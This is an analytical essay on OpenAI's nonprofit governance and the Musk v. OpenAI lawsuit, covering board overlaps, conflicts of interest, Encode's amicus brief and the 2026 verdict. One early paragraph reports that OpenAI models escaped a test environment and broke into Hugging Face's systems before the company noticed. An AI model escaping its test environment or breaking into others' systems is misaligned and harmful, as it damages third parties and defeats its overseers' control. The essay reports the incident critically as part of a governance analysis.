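When the attorneys general announced the terms, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A little evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The names of the models and the committee's concerns are not public.

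Nonprofit control faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

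Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The suspicion is reasonable, but the incident doesn't show that any director put money first, or even knew about the warning signs. It does show that the power to halt releases is limited, since these models did their damage before OpenAI released them. The committee can also oversee how OpenAI develops models. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but hasn't said what the committee knew beforehand.

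The overlap between the two boards is a more basic weakness. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors is largely the power of those nine to remove themselves. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second on 9 September, about seven weeks before its deadline for adding one. The California memorandum asks for a "current" nonprofit director, which Christiano was not when OpenAI signed it, but even OpenAI's critics accept that he counts. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

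In October 2026 critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The publisher is probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because the report card links to a document on the same file host as the coalition's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The report card's most useful evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. Such holdings are a legal problem as well as an embarrassment, because Delaware law protects a PBC's balancing decisions only if the directors are disinterested.

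The report card's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is less convincing. The California memorandum preserved the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, found no public change to the mission since then.

OpenAI's general answer to its critics, published when it completed the restructuring, is that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It didn't answer CalMatters' questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, and neither it nor the Foundation appears to have replied to the report card. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Most of the OpenAI Foundation's home page is about its grant programmes.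 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the new shares for only two months, and it has since announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Encode had warned that no amount of money could make up for losing control. The Foundation has both money and control, but so far it has hired people to give away the money and apparently nobody to help it exercise control.

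A stock market listing would put more pressure on this arrangement. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed in June 2026 but said it had not decided on timing. Bracy and Aguilar want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks of its structure, including the risk that the charity could act on its duty to put its mission above the share price. They would like the charity to do so, but investors still need to know who controls the company.

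OpenAI could go public without ending nonprofit control. The Foundation must approve most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's rights would survive a listing. If investors asked for a say in choosing the board, the Foundation's directors would decide whether to agree. Nine of those eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would be selling the shares.

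## How the court treated the brief

Gonzalez Rogers let Encode file its brief over the objections of the main defendants. She didn't cite it when she denied the injunction in March 2025, and the 2026 trial ended without a decision on the brief's argument.

### Leave to file

OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, refused to consent to the filing. Hoffman had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time, and Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Microsoft also filed a written opposition, which Law360 lists among the papers in the case.

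In its request, Encode stressed that courts have generally shown "great liberality" towards amicus briefs, quoting a 2019 decision from the same federal district. It also cited a Ninth Circuit decision that described an amicus's "classic role" as assisting in a case of general public interest.

Gonzalez Rogers had herself been liberal about admitting outside briefs eight months earlier, when outsiders wanted to support Epic Games, a video game company, in its long dispute with Apple. Apple objected that their briefs would be "neither necessary nor helpful", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2024). She admitted them anyway, citing her "broad discretion" and the outsiders' perspectives on the motion. A footnote in Gonzalez Rogers (2024) lists Musk's X Corp. and Microsoft among the companies,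 so Microsoft had recently benefited from the practice it opposed in Encode's case.

Since she admitted such briefs so easily, her decision to admit Encode's is weak evidence that it persuaded her.

### The March 2025 order

The judge heard Musk's motion for three hours on 4 February 2025. She criticised his filings as vague and broad and indicated that she would probably refuse the injunction, but said that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

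A month later, the judge denied all four of Musk's requests. The three that Encode's brief had not addressed failed badly, according to the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. xAI relied mainly on newspaper articles to prove that OpenAI had told investors not to fund rivals, and the judge treated these as hearsay. xAI admitted that it couldn't produce a declaration from a single investor, and it had raised more than $11 billion in the meantime. Hoffman and Templeton had left OpenAI's board before Musk complained about them. Neither Musk nor Zilis still had a role at OpenAI that would let them sue over self-dealing.

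The request to stop the conversion did better. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property given for a charitable purpose and legally bound to it. No contract or gift document set any terms, so Musk relied on emails. In September 2017 he had told Altman that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman had replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and Musk's chance of winning "a toss-up".

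The judge left little room for Encode's argument because she held that the other parts of the injunction test, including the public interest, were "derivative of, and dependent on" the first, Musk's likelihood of success. If Musk's donations had created a trust, preventing a breach of it would serve the public, but she identified no public interest in stopping the conversion if they hadn't. A strong public interest therefore could not make up for doubts about Musk's case.

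Her reasoning is open to question. The Ninth Circuit's sliding scale can allow an injunction on "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor, and a toss-up seems to meet that standard. As Encode argued, OpenAI, Inc.'s directors also owed a duty to its mission regardless of what Musk and Altman had written to each other. But the claim before her was Musk's, over a trust that he said his own money had created, and enforcing the directors' general duty is a job for an attorney general.

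The judge also based her view of the public interest on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation rather than on Encode's arguments. The certificates state that OpenAI exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, that the technology will benefit the public, and that OpenAI will seek to open source it "when applicable". She accepted that an injunction would benefit the public if a transfer to a for-profit put any of this at risk, and she attributed this argument to the plaintiffs. The passages she quoted don't mention safety. She did not discuss extinction, opinion polls or what a PBC's directors owe to anyone, and the only PBC she named was xAI. Nothing in the order suggests that Encode influenced her thinking, though it may have.

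The judge offered to try the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025, partly because of "the public interest at stake". She expected that the full case wouldn't be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Encode's brief had supported the part of Musk's motion based on the charitable trust claim.

### How much sympathy the judge showed

Some opponents of the conversion thought Musk had done much better than the headlines suggested. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, argued that the main obstacle was Musk's uncertain standing, and that the judge had in effect said an injunction would be justified if his standing were clear. The attorneys general of California and Delaware clearly had standing, so Lovely thought the order put pressure on them to act.

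Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, took a similar view in an interview with Rose Chan Loui, founding director of UCLA law school's center on philanthropy and nonprofits. Chan Loui thought the judge was sympathetic and worried about what would happen to the charity's assets. Encode had offered her to journalists as an expert when it announced its brief.

A pseudonymous blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, pointing out that the judge's favorable remarks were conditional. She said the public interest and the balance of equities would favor Musk if a trust existed. On this reading, she was working through the injunction test, not sending a message. The same blogger later wrote in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* that the central issue was "a question of fact" about whether the founders' early exchanges had created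 a trust or a similar commitment.

Footnote 11 of the order supports the blogger on standing. The judge found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for the purposes of the motion and refused to dismiss his claim for lack of standing, so that was not why he lost the request. An older edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, did not let a settlor, the person who creates a trust, enforce a charitable trust. The current edition does, and the judge followed what she called "the modern trend".

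Lovely was less mistaken than the footnote might suggest, though. A donor whose gift never created a trust isn't a settlor, so if Musk lost the argument about the emails, he would probably lose this basis for standing too. An attorney general would not have had that problem, because the power to supervise a charity doesn't depend on what Musk wrote in 2017.

The judge's sentence about harm is the hardest to reconcile with the blogger's reading. She agreed, without using the word "if", that "significant and irreparable harm is incurred" when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. But she had introduced the passage as "likewise similar" to the conditional ones. She also noted that Musk's claim of irreparable harm looked weaker after February 2025, when he and other buyers offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

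The blogger's account fits the text better, but it doesn't fully explain the offer of an early trial, since the judge could have denied the motion and left the case on its normal schedule. She evidently thought the conversion might be unlawful and the public had a stake in finding out soon, but that is far from agreeing with Encode.

Musk's right to sue remained in dispute. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), California's attorney general refused in April 2025 to grant him and Zilis relator status, which is permission to sue on the state's behalf. A year later, during the trial, the two sides were still arguing over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" Musk's donations. Musk contended that a statute gave rights to donors whose gifts were solicited, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

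### Delaware's brief and the former employees' brief

Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed her own amicus brief in December 2024, and the judge accepted it. She took no position on the injunction. She told the court about her review of the restructuring and warned that she might demand changes or seek an injunction herself if the restructuring didn't comply with Delaware law. She also quoted a passage in *Oberly* that Encode had missed, about "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals.

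Law360's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reports that Musk called Delaware's interest welcome but late, and said the state could not protect the plaintiffs' interests anyway. He was right that Jennings had no duty to protect xAI. But she did have a duty to protect the charity's beneficiaries, the people Encode was worried about, and her brief gave the judge a reason to leave the matter to her. The judge cited neither Jennings's brief nor Encode's, so she did not single Encode out.

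A third group was less successful. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that ending the nonprofit's controlling role would betray the employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025). Their conclusion was close to Encode's, and they knew far more about OpenAI than Encode did.

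The judge refused leave to file the brief. She wrote in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

Her reasons for accepting one brief and refusing the other can only be inferred. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* argued that the former employees had described meetings, memos and promises, as witnesses do, and that Musk could have called them to testify if he wanted their evidence. Encode, in the commenter's view, had no first-hand facts to offer and instead gave a view of the public interest that neither side represented. The blogger who wrote the post wasn't convinced, because Encode had cited opinion polls, which are also facts, and much of its brief read like policy argument.

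Another commenter gave a simpler explanation based on when the briefs were filed. Encode filed its brief on a motion for a preliminary injunction, where the judge has to look at evidence and consider the public interest. The former employees filed theirs when OpenAI and Microsoft were asking her to dismiss claims. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so more facts are of little use. This explanation is more convincing because the judge's footnote refers to the issues "needed to resolve the instant motions". If it is right, the former employees might have had a better chance if they had filed in December.

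### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

In 2025, after Encode supported Musk in the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed the group and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, for documents. Calvin wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with the subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been backing SB 53, a California AI safety bill that had become law in September. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

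Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had inserted itself into active litigation on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know about its involvement and funding. He called the subpoena a routine step.

The question about funding was fair, because Encode had disclosed only who paid for its brief and OpenAI had reason to wonder whether a competitor was behind its critics. It is much less clear how messages about a state bill were relevant to whether Musk's emails had created a charitable trust.

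### The 2026 verdict

The question the judge had called a toss-up went to trial, though later than she had offered. At a hearing in January 2026, she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). She then refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial, Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported.

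Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began in late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Ending the for-profit status would have undone much of the restructuring that Encode had tried to prevent.

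The jury never got that far. OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had happened before 2021, too long before he sued, as The American Bazaar reported. The nine jurors agreed on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation. Their role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding that day, OPB reported, and dismissed both claims as untimely. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

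So nobody decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had breached it. The finding about the deadline has little bearing on Encode's argument, because Encode was objecting to a plan that OpenAI had just published. But Encode had no claim of its own, so its argument could go no further in that court than Musk's case did.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, complaining that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". It is unclear how far he has taken the appeal. The judge had suggested that it would be difficult, because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even if he won the appeal, he would most likely get only another chance to prove that his emails with Altman had created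 a trust.
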